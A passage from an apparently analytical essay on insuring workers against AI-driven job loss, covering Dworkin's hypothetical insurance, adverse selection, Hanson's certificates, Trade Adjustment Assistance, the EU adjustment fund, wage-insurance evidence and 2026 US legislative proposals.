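Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 would buy benefits and retraining for $800 a year, 25 would buy only benefits for $600, and 15 would buy nothing. A government that gives everyone the majority's policy makes 40 people pay for something they would have declined. Parr accepts that his approach leaves room for dispute here, but argues that a government would end up with the same kinds of policy whether it copied the average buyer or leaned towards the more cautious ones. That is plausible for the kinds of policy but much less so for the amounts, which governments argue about most.

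The 25 who wanted only cash also have a version of the complaint that Parr set out to avoid, because their taxes pay for other people's attachment to work. Their complaint is weaker than it would be against a government that had declared work superior, because the same procedure would have produced cash benefits and no courses if most people had cared only about the money.

Some people deny that a hypothetical insurance purchase can bind anyone. Pomona College (2023) expresses the objection in the words of someone who never bought the policy: "I never exercised any options!" Dworkin could hardly dismiss this, since he had argued in the 1970s that Rawls's hypothetical contract was no contract at all. Earlier notes from Pomona College (2017) acknowledge that hypothetical insurance does not turn brute luck into a chosen risk as real insurance does, and present it as the closest Dworkin thinks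 we can get.

The objection succeeds if the imaginary purchase is supposed to create the duty to pay. It is much weaker if the duty comes from the belief that a society should share the costs of bad luck, and the purchase only measures those costs. Someone who rejects that belief, as a follower of Nozick would, has no reason to care what insurance people would have bought.

Other critics think hypothetical insurance gives too little. If two clerks each have half cover and only one loses a job, that clerk ends up $15,000 worse off without having done anything different. Williams and Otsuka, in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, debate whether this is fair. Otsuka holds that people who had no affordable way to insure fully have not had equality, since the unlucky still have reason to envy the lucky. Dworkin replied that people should be "equally situated with respect to risk" but need not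 be equal once the outcome is known. Otherwise, he argued, a society would have to spend almost without limit on losses that money can barely repair, which no one would choose in advance. That reply is convincing for severe illness, where full repair may be impossible, but less convincing for lost wages, which money can replace exactly. For lost wages, the only good reasons for partial cover are the price of full cover and its effect on the search for work.

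### Why so few people can buy cover

Insurers sell policies against death, illness, fire and lawsuits, but hardly any against losing a job. The best explanation, from the economist Nathaniel Hendren, is that people know too much about their own risk. Suppose half the workers in the example have a 1% risk and half have 3%. At the average premium of $600, the safer workers would pay twice the $300 their cover is worth. If they know this, they leave, and the price for everyone else rises to $900. Insurers call this adverse selection, and Dworkin's third condition rules it out by assumption.

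Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, tested the explanation with a survey that asked Americans over 50 how likely they were to lose their jobs in the next twelve months. Their answers helped predict who lost their jobs, even after he allowed for industry, occupation, pay, length of service and age. In a second survey, households cut their spending on food by 2.7% one to two years before a job loss. On his higher estimates, people would pay about 60% more than the fair price for insurance. Insurers would have to charge at least 70% more than the fair price to break even, and his central estimates are above 300%. For the $600 policy, buyers would pay up to about $960, while an insurer would need at least $1,020 and probably more than $2,400.

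The few attempts to sell such cover fit this account. PayCheck Guardian entered the US market in 2008 and stopped selling in 2009, which industry consultants attributed to buyers knowing their own situation better than the company did. IncomeAssure topped up state benefits to half of a worker's pay, and Hendren roughly estimates that it charged more than 500% above the fair price. Time described a top-up policy of this type that cost about $1,000 a year on an income of $105,000 and paid nothing for the first six months, a delay that keeps out people who already expect to be laid off. Five years after its launch, a couple of thousand policies were in force.

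Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?* reports that a start-up called Singularity has announced insurance specifically for job loss from AI. The policy pays up to half of take-home pay for three, six or twelve months if the policyholder is laid off and the company's own index of AI displacement passes an agreed threshold. Using the index avoids arguments about whether AI caused a particular layoff. But when the index passes the threshold, many policyholders are likely to claim together, so the company would face the same problem as the pool in which all 10,000 jobs go at once.

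AI may weaken the problem that Hendren found, since a clerk may have no idea that an employer is about to buy software. The bigger worry is then that many workers will claim at once. A compulsory public scheme keeps workers in safe jobs from leaving the pool, but it can still run short of money. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes compulsory cover for employees and freelancers, and points out that in a recession claims surge just as contributions shrink.

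### Hanson's proposal

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a way for workers to insure themselves, without an insurance company, against the extreme case in which machines take most jobs within a few years. A financial firm takes a broad set of assets, such as global funds of shares, bonds and property, and splits each unit into two certificates. The holder of the first certificate receives the asset if machines take most jobs by a set date, and the holder of the second receives it if they don't. The two certificates together are always worth exactly one unit, so the firm takes no risk. Workers buy the first kind, and investors who think the event unlikely buy the second.

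Suppose a unit costs $100 and the first certificate sells for $10. A worker who spends $30,000 on these certificates over several years will own $300,000 of assets if the event happens. An investor who pays $90 for the other certificate gets the full $100 unit if it doesn't, about 11% more than the same money would buy directly. The assets are set aside before the event, so the plan doesn't fail if everyone claims at once. The certificate prices would also give a running estimate of how likely investors think the event is.

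Hanson calculates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk of job loss costs about $300 a year. That policy would replace one year of wages. A 45-year-old who wanted to replace twenty years of wages would need $600,000 of cover, which would cost about $6,000 in the first year, or a fifth of their pay.

Hanson suggests, as one possibility, that the certificates pay out if the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years. A clerk displaced in an ordinary year would get no payout, although the certificates might rise in price if such a fall began to look likely. The labour force also includes people who are looking for work, so the certificates would not pay out if millions of people lost their jobs but kept looking. A better definition would use the share of people who have jobs. Hanson thinks US regulation may prevent firms from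 selling such certificates to workers, and says he has yet to persuade anyone who worries about AI to pursue the idea.

Workers can already get a rough substitute for insurance by buying shares in AI companies, which should rise if AI takes over their work. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) explains that this gives only partial protection because much of the wealth will be in founders' stakes and in companies that do not yet exist, and ordinary investors can't buy either. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper and says that one proposition, on whether households would block AI development, is wrong as written.

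In one of the paper's scenarios, total consumption grows tenfold, but a typical household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so its consumption halves. Government transfers funded by a 30% tax on the owners of AI would raise the household to about 3.5 times its old consumption, even if more than a quarter of the money were wasted. A government can therefore insure a risk that no pool of workers could, because it can tax the winners afterward. This works only if it can reach them. Hanson warns that a region that plans to tax some of its residents to support others could fail badly, and if the owners live abroad there may be little to tax.

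### Risks that people can see coming

Dworkin contrasts brute luck with option luck, which is the result of a risk that someone "should have anticipated and might have declined". Losing money on shares is bad option luck, and being hit by a meteorite is bad brute luck. An office worker who trained in 2005 and loses their job to AI is much closer to the meteorite case. A student who starts training today for a highly exposed occupation, such as translation, after years of warnings about AI is harder to classify.

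This student could have anticipated the risk, but only vaguely, since forecasters disagree about which jobs will go. How much of the risk the student could have avoided depends on the alternatives. If the safest career realistically open to them carries a 2% yearly risk and translation carries 6%, only the extra four percentage points come from the student's choice. Under the earlier figures, everyone would share the first $600 of the premium, and the student could fairly be asked to pay the other $1,200 or accept less cover. If society paid the whole $1,800, it would be subsidising people to enter the occupations most likely to shrink.

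But almost no one sells the extra cover. The student could choose a career but not whether to insure it, and for Dworkin the chance to insure makes such inequalities fair. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, goes further and argues that no one should ever be held responsible for being lucky or unlucky. If two students take the same course and only one finds work, their choices cannot explain the difference.

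The best answer is probably a public scheme that covers the student for the ordinary risk of unemployment and offers cover for any additional risk at a fair price. US unemployment insurance often pays such a student nothing, whatever they trained for, because, as Fortune reports, recent graduates are less likely to have earned enough to qualify.

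## Whether help should depend on the cause of the job loss

US states base eligibility for unemployment insurance on what people earned and how their last job ended, not on whether the employer bought software or ran out of customers. Unemployment insurance is a form of **general support**, which is open to anyone who loses a job through no fault of their own. **Cause-specific support** goes only to people who lost their jobs for a particular reason, such as imports or AI, and is usually more generous.

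Suppose four neighbours each earn $50,000 a year and lose their jobs in the same month. An insurer replaces a claims clerk with AI. A factory lays off a furniture maker after losing its customers to cheap imports. A building firm lays off a bricklayer in a recession. A restaurant closes because its owner never kept proper accounts, leaving its cook out of work. All four have the same savings and pay the same rent.

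Until 2022 the US government would have given the furniture maker much more help than the others. In most states all four could have claimed unemployment insurance for about 26 weeks, leaving aside emergency extensions. The furniture maker could then have kept receiving the same weekly payment while retraining, for up to 130 weeks in total. At a hypothetical $450 a week, the furniture maker could have received up to $58,500, and the other three $11,700 each.

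This difference is hard to defend with the insurance argument. Parr does not assume that technological unemployment is morally distinctive, and says he would welcome his conclusions also applying to job losses from recessions or globalisation. They seem to apply, since buyers in the fair insurance market would want cover whatever the reason for the loss. If a worker has a 2% yearly chance of losing $30,000 and a quarter of that risk comes from AI, cover for AI alone costs $150 a year instead of $600, but it pays nothing in three job losses out of four. AI-only cover would make sense as a top-up only if losing a job to AI did more damage than losing it in other ways.

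### What could justify special treatment

One reason for a special scheme is that automation produces a gain that the government can tax. The insurer saves the clerk's wages, and shoppers save money on imported furniture, but hardly anyone gains from a recession. In *Automation, Unemployment, and Taxation*, Parr (2022) argues that a society can embrace automation as long as it creates new opportunities for work to compensate people whose livelihoods automation destroys. But the gain is only a possible source of money. The government could tax the insurer's profits and spend the proceeds on all four neighbours. In a post for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, Parr prefers a higher tax on the profits of all firms to a tax on firms that automate.

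Another reason for tying help to the cause of job loss is political. According to *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2024), a briefing from the Washington International Trade Association, US policymakers believed that offsetting individual losses from trade would make it easier to expand trade. This bargain works for trade because Congress votes on trade policy, and workers who fear for their jobs can lobby against it. No legislature votes on whether an insurer may buy software. A government might still offer special help to people displaced by AI to head off demands for a ban, but this would be a strategic choice. The clerk would have more political leverage than the cook, but no better claim to help.

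The best reason to make help depend on the cause of the job loss is that AI can permanently destroy the value of a skill. Wong, in *Structural unemployment and structural injustice*, separates structural unemployment, caused largely by changes such as new technology and offshoring, from the unemployment that comes with economic cycles. By this definition, the clerk and the furniture maker are both structurally unemployed. The bricklayer can expect work when building picks up, and another restaurant can hire the cook. Some historical evidence supports the distinction. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, which found that when telephone operators' jobs were automated, later cohorts of young people went into other occupations, but the existing operators suffered.

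Whether AI caused a job loss is only a rough guide to whether the worker's skills have lost their value. An insurance clerk whose employer goes bankrupt just as every other insurer is buying AI will struggle as much as one whose own employer automated. Another clerk may lose a job to AI and find one at the same pay within a month. A government could instead base extra help on the harm itself, by offering it to anyone who is still out of work after six months or whose new job pays much less. Wage insurance, which covers part of a fall in pay, can work this way.

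### Proving that AI caused a job loss

A special scheme also needs a way to tell which job losses AI caused. The employer usually knows most about this, but has reasons both to exaggerate AI's role and to conceal it.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed staff find new work, keeps the best-known count of the reasons employers give for job cuts. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers have attributed 142,393 US job cuts to AI so far in 2026, which is 21% of all cuts. The figure at the same point in 2025 was 54,694. The count has risen unevenly this year. It was already about 112,000 in mid-August (The Irish Times, *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?*, 2026) and only 112,713 in mid-October (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026), but it then rose by nearly 30,000 in about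 six weeks. A few large announcements could explain the jump. Companies surely did not stop adopting AI in late summer, so the count reflects what employers choose to announce.

Some employers attribute layoffs to AI because it sounds better than falling sales. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on layoffs, cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers in which 59% admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The committee also mentions that Oracle laid off about 30,000 people to pay for AI infrastructure. AI is part of the reason they lost their jobs, but no software took over their work, so it isn't obvious whether a special scheme should cover them.

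Other employers may be hiding the role of AI. Since March 2025 New York has asked companies that file notice of a large layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. According to The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), more than 160 companies filed in the first year or so and none ticked it. Perhaps AI caused none of these layoffs, or perhaps employers were unsure whether they had to answer, what counts as automation, or whether it must be the only cause, because the state never amended the underlying law.

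Companies would have more reason to hide AI's role in layoffs if admitting it cost them money. A bill in New York would give workers replaced by AI a ninety-day transition, with either continued pay or retraining. For 100 people earning $50,000 a year, ninety days' pay comes to about $1.2 million, which a company might avoid by calling the layoffs a restructuring. If the government paid for the benefits instead, employers would have a reason to blame AI, because doing so would cost them nothing and help the workers they were dismissing.

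An early version of California's SB 951 shows the difficulty of tying a right to the cause of a layoff. It would have given workers displaced by AI at larger firms the first chance to bid for other jobs with the same employer. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected that workers laid off for other reasons would have no such right. That version also applied only if AI had caused the layoff "in whole", so an employer could have avoided it by pointing to any other factor.

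The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, which GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces, covers layoffs that AI or other automation causes "in whole or in substantial part". It drops the special rights and gives all workers in a mass layoff the same 60 days' notice. If AI is a substantial cause, the employer must also report how many jobs it replaced, which tasks it will do and what type of system it is. The law does not define "substantial", and it applies only when an employer lays off at least 50 people within 30 days at a site with 75 or more staff, or when a site closes or moves far away. An insurer that dismisses 20 clerks would therefore normally report nothing. Connecticut now also requires employers to address AI in layoff notices.

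None of these notices identifies people whom employers never hired, although the fall in hiring of young workers is the strongest sign so far that AI is affecting employment. The early version of SB 951 required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI. The final law replaced this with a study, due by 2028, of AI's effects on hiring. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2026 would go further by requiring businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In late August its sponsors were still pressing the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). But even a perfect report would list only unfilled jobs, so a graduate who had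 sent out 100 applications still could not show which of those jobs she would have got.

Mistakes would be common even if everyone reported honestly. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs, 100 of them because of AI. Officials correctly recognise 80 of these cases, but wrongly attribute one in five of the other 900 losses, or 180, to AI. They approve 260 people, more than two thirds of them by mistake, and turn away 20 who should have qualified. At the same error rates, the share approved by mistake would be even higher if AI caused fewer of the losses.

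Mistakes matter less if governments use the reports only for statistics, which is what Congress has mostly considered. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2026), by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reviews six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 that mainly aim to collect better data and support training. One of them, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would have companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify in advance which workers are likely to lose their jobs. It also doubts that pilot programs, grants and employer tax credits could expand fast enough if job losses came quickly.

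### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The main precedent for a cause-specific scheme is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022), workers who had been laid off or threatened with layoff had to petition the Department of Labor as a group, though a union, the firm or a state agency could file for them. The department then investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. If it certified the group, each member applied to a state agency for benefits, which included training, income support during training, and wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over.

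Foreign competition did not have to be the only cause of a layoff. Suppose a furniture factory loses customers to imports, buys robots to cut costs and then lays off 60 people. The workers could reasonably argue that imports had contributed importantly to the layoffs. If the factory had bought the same robots for any other reason, they would have had no claim, although they would have been just as badly off.

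TAA missed a lot of people. Workers had to document that they had lost their jobs because of globalisation, and the department's review was long and came with no short-term support, according to WITA. People whose group never filed got nothing. From July 2021 the programme also turned away new groups of service workers and most workers whose jobs had moved to a country without a US free trade agreement. Customs records and lost orders can help show that imports caused a job loss. There is much less evidence when an insurer lets software handle more claims each month and doesn't replace the clerks who leave.

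The programme was fragile because it was tied to trade policy. Congress usually renewed it alongside measures to expand trade, and wrote expiry dates into the law. Eligibility had already narrowed in January 2014, according to another Congressional Research Service paper, before Congress restored it in 2015. On 1 July 2022 the authority to certify new groups ran out. The House had twice passed bills to extend it, but neither extension became law. By 9 December 2024, according to United Steelworkers' *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024), 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were awaiting investigations that the US Department of Labor had no power to carry out. The department tells workers that it may not accept or decide petitions "until further notice". A scheme for people displaced by AI could end the same way if politicians created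 it in exchange for accepting AI and later no longer needed that bargain.

### The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund

The European Union also started with a scheme for workers displaced by trade, but gradually stopped making help depend on the cause of the job loss. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the history. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund began in 2007 for workers who lost their jobs through changes in world trade. In 2009 the EU added people laid off because of the financial crisis, and from 2014 the fund covered any new global crisis. Since 2021 it has covered any large restructuring "regardless of its cause", and the law names digitisation and automation as examples of causes.

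Eligibility for the EU's fund for displaced workers now depends mainly on the number of jobs lost. EUR-Lex's *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (2021-2027)*, a summary on the EU's law website, puts the threshold at 200 jobs, down from 500. The losses can be at one company or across a region within four months, or in one sector of a region within six. Self-employed people count towards the total, which could help freelancers. Smaller cases can qualify if the damage to the local economy is serious. The cause still matters for government workers, who get no help from the fund if they lose their jobs to budget cuts.

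These rules would treat the clerk and the furniture maker alike, and the bricklayer too if enough building workers in the region lost their jobs. The cook would probably get nothing, because a single restaurant closure is too small. A test based on numbers is much easier to apply than one based on cause, but it is no fairer to people who lose their jobs alone. It also gives no help to graduates looking for a first job.

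Only national governments can apply to the fund, and some rarely do. The EU then pays at least 60% of the cost of services such as training, careers advice and help with starting a business. The fund is also small. The European Commission's *Activities of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers* (2023) records requests for about €39 million in 11 cases over 2021 and 2022, or about €3.5 million each. Congress gave TAA $540 million for the 2022 financial year alone, before automatic cuts.

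In April 2026 the European Parliament approved a change, already agreed with the Council, to help workers before they lose their jobs. A company that plans at least 200 redundancies could ask its government to apply for money to retrain the staff for other roles, there or elsewhere. This could suit automation, because a company often knows months ahead which jobs its software will replace. But the company must ask for the help and pay the national share of the cost, so workers with an unwilling employer would wait until they were dismissed. The rules governing the fund expire at the end of 2027.

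### The case for general schemes

The Argument makes the case for general support mostly on the grounds that it is hard to predict whom AI will displace. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would replace them. Radiology is now more popular than ever. A government that had taken his advice and subsidised radiologists' wages or retraining would have spent the money on people who didn't need it. A government could make the same mistake today by designing a programme for young workers if AI turns out to hurt mainly people in mid-career.

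The article therefore rejects "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and recommends repairing unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state and covers workers in any industry. The system struggled badly with the number of claims during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many people still do not qualify or find it hard to apply. Fixing these problems would help whether the next wave of layoffs came from AI or a financial crisis. GovAI also counts stronger unemployment insurance as part of a fuller response.

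The argument from uncertainty is persuasive about eligibility, but it does not show that everyone needs the same help. If 500 claims clerks in one city lose their jobs to software, the employment office should know so that it can offer them courses in other work. Notices like California's are useful for this, and if eligibility does not depend on them, no one would lose benefits because of an employer's mistake or lie. The office could also open those courses to the cook.

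General schemes also leave out some people who are out of work. A reader of The Argument points out that unemployment insurance runs out after about half a year and pays nothing to someone who quit a job to try contract work. If AI left few jobs to apply for, people's income would depend on how their last job ended. The reader adds that removing the time limit and the conditions one by one would eventually turn the scheme into a basic income.

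## Unemployment benefits and wage insurance

Unemployment insurance pays people while they have no job, and wage insurance pays them after they take a lower-paid one. A government that offers general support can use either or both, but they help different people and reward different behaviour.

### How each one works

In the United States, unemployment insurance pays roughly half of a worker's former wages each week, up to a maximum that each state sets, for up to 26 weeks in most states. Claimants must keep looking for work, and the payments stop when they take a full-time job. The payments give people time to wait for a good offer, but they also reduce what people gain by accepting a mediocre one. For example, a claims clerk who earned $50,000 a year and gets $450 a week in benefits would gain $319 a week by taking a full-time job that pays $40,000 a year, or $769 a week.

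Wage insurance pays people only once they are back at work, so those who search but can't find a job get nothing from it. The further someone's pay has fallen, the more they receive. If it covers half of the clerk's $10,000 pay cut, it adds $96 a week and raises the gain from taking the job to $415. This rewards a quick return to work and makes lower-paid jobs more attractive.

The main American example of wage insurance was an option within TAA, which has taken no new groups since 2022. Workers aged 50 or over could skip the training that TAA normally required and instead receive half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. The total could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000 a year. A worker whose pay fell from $45,000 to $37,000 received $4,000 a year, or $8,000 in total. If it fell to $33,000, the worker received $6,000 a year and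 reached the cap after 20 months. Once a worker's loss exceeded $10,000 a year, the cap meant that the share covered fell as the loss grew.

Both kinds of payment are small compared with the long-run cost of losing a job. The clerk who lost $120,000 over ten years would collect $11,700 in unemployment insurance during six months of job searching. A clerk who was over 50 and displaced by trade could have added $10,000 in wage insurance. Together the payments come to 18% of the loss.

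### The evidence on wage insurance

The best evidence comes from the TAA option. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, followed 76,500 people who lost their jobs at about 1,000 firms. They compared workers just below and just above 50, the minimum age for wage insurance. Comparing people who received payments with people who did not would have been misleading, because only workers whose pay had fallen could receive them. A 49-year-old and a 50-year-old from the same factory have much the same prospects, so if employment jumps at exactly 50, eligibility is probably the reason.

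Other rules also change at 50, notably those for disability insurance, and these changes tend to reduce employment. The researchers therefore measured the jump at 50 among workers whose TAA petitions the government denied, and subtracted it from the jump among workers whose petitions it approved.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, and the effect faded to zero after four. Over those four years, people just too young to qualify earned an average of $68,630. Eligible workers earned about $18,000 (26%) more, not counting the insurance payments. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner, with eligible workers spending about four months less out of work in total.

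Hyman and colleagues found no sign that workers settled for poor jobs because the government was topping up their pay, or that they stayed on low wages after the payments ended. They also found no evidence that wage insurance helped people move into growing industries, which many of its advocates had hoped it would do. Most of the workers changed industry, but eligible workers did so no more often than the others.

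The study estimates that the programme more than paid for itself. This example follows the study's calculation but uses invented benefit and tax rates. Suppose wage insurance costs the government $8,000 for one worker and brings that worker back to a job three months earlier. At $450 a week, the government saves $5,850 in unemployment benefits. If the worker also earns an extra $18,000 and pays a fifth of it in tax, the government collects another $3,600, for a net saving of $1,450.

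These results may not carry over to a national scheme for people displaced by AI. They describe workers aged about 50, who have less time than younger workers to recover from a bad job. The comparison group was also unusual, because workers under 50 could get TAA's long unemployment payments only if they trained, and both the payments and the training may have kept them out of work. The researchers got similar results when they simulated less generous benefits, but a simulation is weaker evidence than a second comparison group. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) also points out that employers might offer lower wages if they knew that many applicants would receive a subsidy. Part of the money would then go to the employers.

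Two earlier schemes abroad achieved much less. In Canada's Earnings Supplement Project, researchers offered wage insurance to a random sample of workers in five cities. It covered 75% of the gap between old and new pay for two years, which was more generous than the American scheme, but it had modest effects and few eligible people used it. Germany's Entgeltsicherung ("pay protection") offered people aged 50 and over half the gap in the first year and 30% in the second. When researchers told a group of eligible workers about it, awareness rose but participation hardly did, so their estimates of its effect on employment were too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

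Hyman and colleagues think the entry rules are largely to blame. Canadian workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and in a follow-up survey the main obstacle was finding suitable work in time. German workers had to apply before starting the new job, so anyone who learned of the scheme after that was ineligible. Interviews in other German studies found that job centres did little to promote the scheme. Another Canadian programme, the Self-Sufficiency Project, supports this explanation. It gave people a year to find full-time work and paid half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark. Its effects were close to the American ones, and it paid for itself.

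A randomized experiment is usually better evidence than a comparison around an age cutoff, so the weak Canadian result shouldn't be dismissed. But the experiment mostly tested an offer that people could not use in time. The evidence supports trying wage insurance with simple rules and no early deadline, though it is much too thin to assume that a national scheme would cost nothing.

### Whether longer benefits delay the return to work

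Michael Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, oppose expanding the safety net in response to AI. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, they argue that such programmes have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. Economists have studied one part of this claim for decades. They generally find that longer unemployment benefits delay the return to work, but by much less than the length of the extension.

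Germany used to set the length of benefits by a claimant's exact age, so researchers could compare people just above and below each age cutoff. *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance Over the Business Cycle* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender, 2012) found that each extra month of benefits kept people out of work for roughly three or four days longer, and that the effect was no larger in recessions. Missouri abruptly cut its maximum by 16 weeks in 2011, and *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply* (Johnston and Mas, 2018) found that each month cut shortened time out of work by about nine days. If these estimates hold for larger changes, extending benefits from 26 to 52 weeks would keep the average claimant out of work about three weeks longer by the German estimate and eight weeks longer by the Missouri one.

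The effect on the national unemployment rate also seems to be small. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States extended benefits to as long as 99 weeks in some states. Rothstein (2011), in *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search in the Great Recession*, estimated that this raised the unemployment rate, then around 9%, by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. At least half of the increase came from people who kept looking for work when they would otherwise have given up.

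Some of the delay is also an intended effect of the insurance. *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (Chetty, 2008) attributed about 60% of it to people short of cash who could now afford to keep searching, and the rest to the smaller financial gain from taking a job. But the extra time does not seem to lead to better jobs. A later study of the German data by the same researchers found that longer benefits slightly lowered people's pay in their next job, probably because employers offer less to people who have been out of work for longer.

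All these estimates come from labour markets where the claimants' old kind of job still existed. If AI removes most jobs in an occupation, benefits will account for less of the time people spend out of work. But generous benefits could also encourage people to keep waiting for jobs that will not come back.

### The proposals of 2026

The most detailed plan is the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a draft U.S. Senate bill from Ron Wyden and three other Democrats. By 2028, every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and pay 75% of a claimant's former wage, measured over their best recent quarter. A state could cap the weekly payment, but not below two thirds of its average wage.

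In a state where the average wage is $1,200 a week, the cap would be at least $800. The clerk would get $721 a week instead of $450, or $18,750 over 26 weeks instead of $11,700. The clerk would then have little reason to take the $769-a-week job while benefits last. Workers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on wages but not on unemployment benefits, so the job would leave the clerk about $11 a week worse off. The Act does not include wage insurance, but adding the $96 a week from the earlier example would make the clerk about $85 a week better off in work. Wage insurance therefore becomes more useful as unemployment benefits become more generous.

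The draft Act would also help some people who have recently started work. Many states ignore a claimant's most recent months of earnings, so a graduate who starts a job in January and loses it on 1 July may have only one quarter of earnings that counts, when the state requires two. The Act would make states count the latest completed quarter if the claimant would otherwise fail to qualify. It would also protect people who are looking only for part-time work, as long as they want at least 20 hours a week or half their usual hours.

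Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%. That would help in a deep recession, but job losses among young people in occupations exposed to AI would barely raise the rate above its present 4.0%, so their benefits would still run out after six months.

Two new programmes would go further. One, Transition Wages, would support people displaced by technological change while they retrain. Blake reports that it would provide up to 26 extra weeks of payments, and cites a Roll Call report that income support could last up to two years. Eligibility under this part of the Act depends on why someone lost their job, so a bricklayer laid off in a recession might have to rely on ordinary benefits.

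The other programme is a jobseeker's allowance for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover, including gig workers. The Act builds on a 2025 bill whose version of the allowance covered self-employed people and new entrants to the labour force, according to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025). The legislation tracker BillTrack50 gives that bill's starting rate as $250 a week, with more when unemployment is high. At that rate, a graduate who found no work for a year would receive $13,000, which is below the official poverty line for a single person, but most such graduates would get nothing now.

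A jobseeker's allowance still doesn't fit freelancers well. An illustrator whose commissions fall by half has lost as much as many laid-off workers, but still has some work and has no date on which the job ended. The 2025 bill would have let recipients keep some earnings, which would have helped an illustrator whose remaining income is low but done little for one whose income fell from $80,000 to $40,000.

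The bill's prospects have improved since Wyden released it. Blake wrote in October that it was unlikely to pass because Democrats lacked a Senate majority, but they have since won both chambers (Harris 2026, *The First 10 Things Congress Should Do for Working Families*). The new Congress will have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

*AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), from the centre-left US think tank Third Way, proposes a national unemployment system with a guaranteed minimum benefit, wider eligibility and automatic extensions when layoffs rise. It also proposes federal wage insurance for people "over a certain age" who must take a lower-paid job because of AI, such as a 56-year-old whose new job pays much less than the old one.

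The memo does not set the qualifying age, the share of the pay gap covered, the length of the payments or the minimum benefit. It ties wage insurance to AI, which would leave out a 56-year-old whose employer lost its customers to a rival. Young people would be too young for wage insurance, and those without a previous wage would have no pay gap to insure. Whether the plan helps freelancers depends on what "wider eligibility" means.

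**Litan's transition insurance.** Robert Litan, an economist who has proposed forms of wage insurance since the 1980s, has published a costed scheme for workers affected by AI, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. In *Wage insurance*, a Brookings Institution paper from Barack Obama's presidency, he presented wage insurance as a policy that both parties could support. Laid-off workers who took lower-paid jobs would receive payments based on how much income they had lost. Litan hoped that this would keep people in the labour force, because long-term unemployment is hard to escape, and add to the support unemployment insurance gives the economy in a downturn. Wage insurance of this kind does not require anyone to prove that AI caused a layoff, but it excludes people without a former wage to compare, including new graduates and, unless the scheme uses tax records,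 most freelancers.

**Union-run benefits.** Hertel-Fernandez would let workers choose between their state's unemployment insurance fund and one run by a union or another certified worker organisation, which would pay benefits, match people with jobs and arrange training. Payroll contributions from employers and workers, along with federal subsidies, would finance the funds, and each worker's contributions would move with the worker. Funds could charge extra for additional services.

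The plan is meant to strengthen unions as well as support the unemployed. Union membership has fallen from about a third of US workers in the 1950s to about a tenth, and Hertel-Fernandez expects people to join unions that helped them when they lost a job. Someone who wants better benefits but not stronger unions has no reason to prefer the plan to the Wyden bill. A union fund might also give members more leeway to turn down low-paid work, which could lead them to better jobs or lengthen their search.

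If one fund covered mostly claims clerks, AI could lead most of its members to claim benefits at once. Hertel-Fernandez would have the state transfer enough money to cover the benefits of everyone who chose a union fund, so the state would keep most of this risk. Freelancers and new entrants have no payroll contributions to move, so a choice of fund would not help them unless Congress also widened eligibility. Hertel-Fernandez says Congress must close the gaps in the current system.

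The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announces the Wyden bill without estimating its cost, though a proposed tax on data centres would help pay for it. Third Way gives figures only for the taxes it would raise. The costs per million recipients can be roughly estimated. Paying people like the clerk the higher benefit for the full 26 weeks would cost about $7 billion more than now. A $250 weekly allowance over the same period would cost $6.5 billion. Wage insurance on the old TAA terms would cost at most $10 billion, and possibly much less after savings on benefits and extra tax revenue.

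### A share of the old wage or a flat sum

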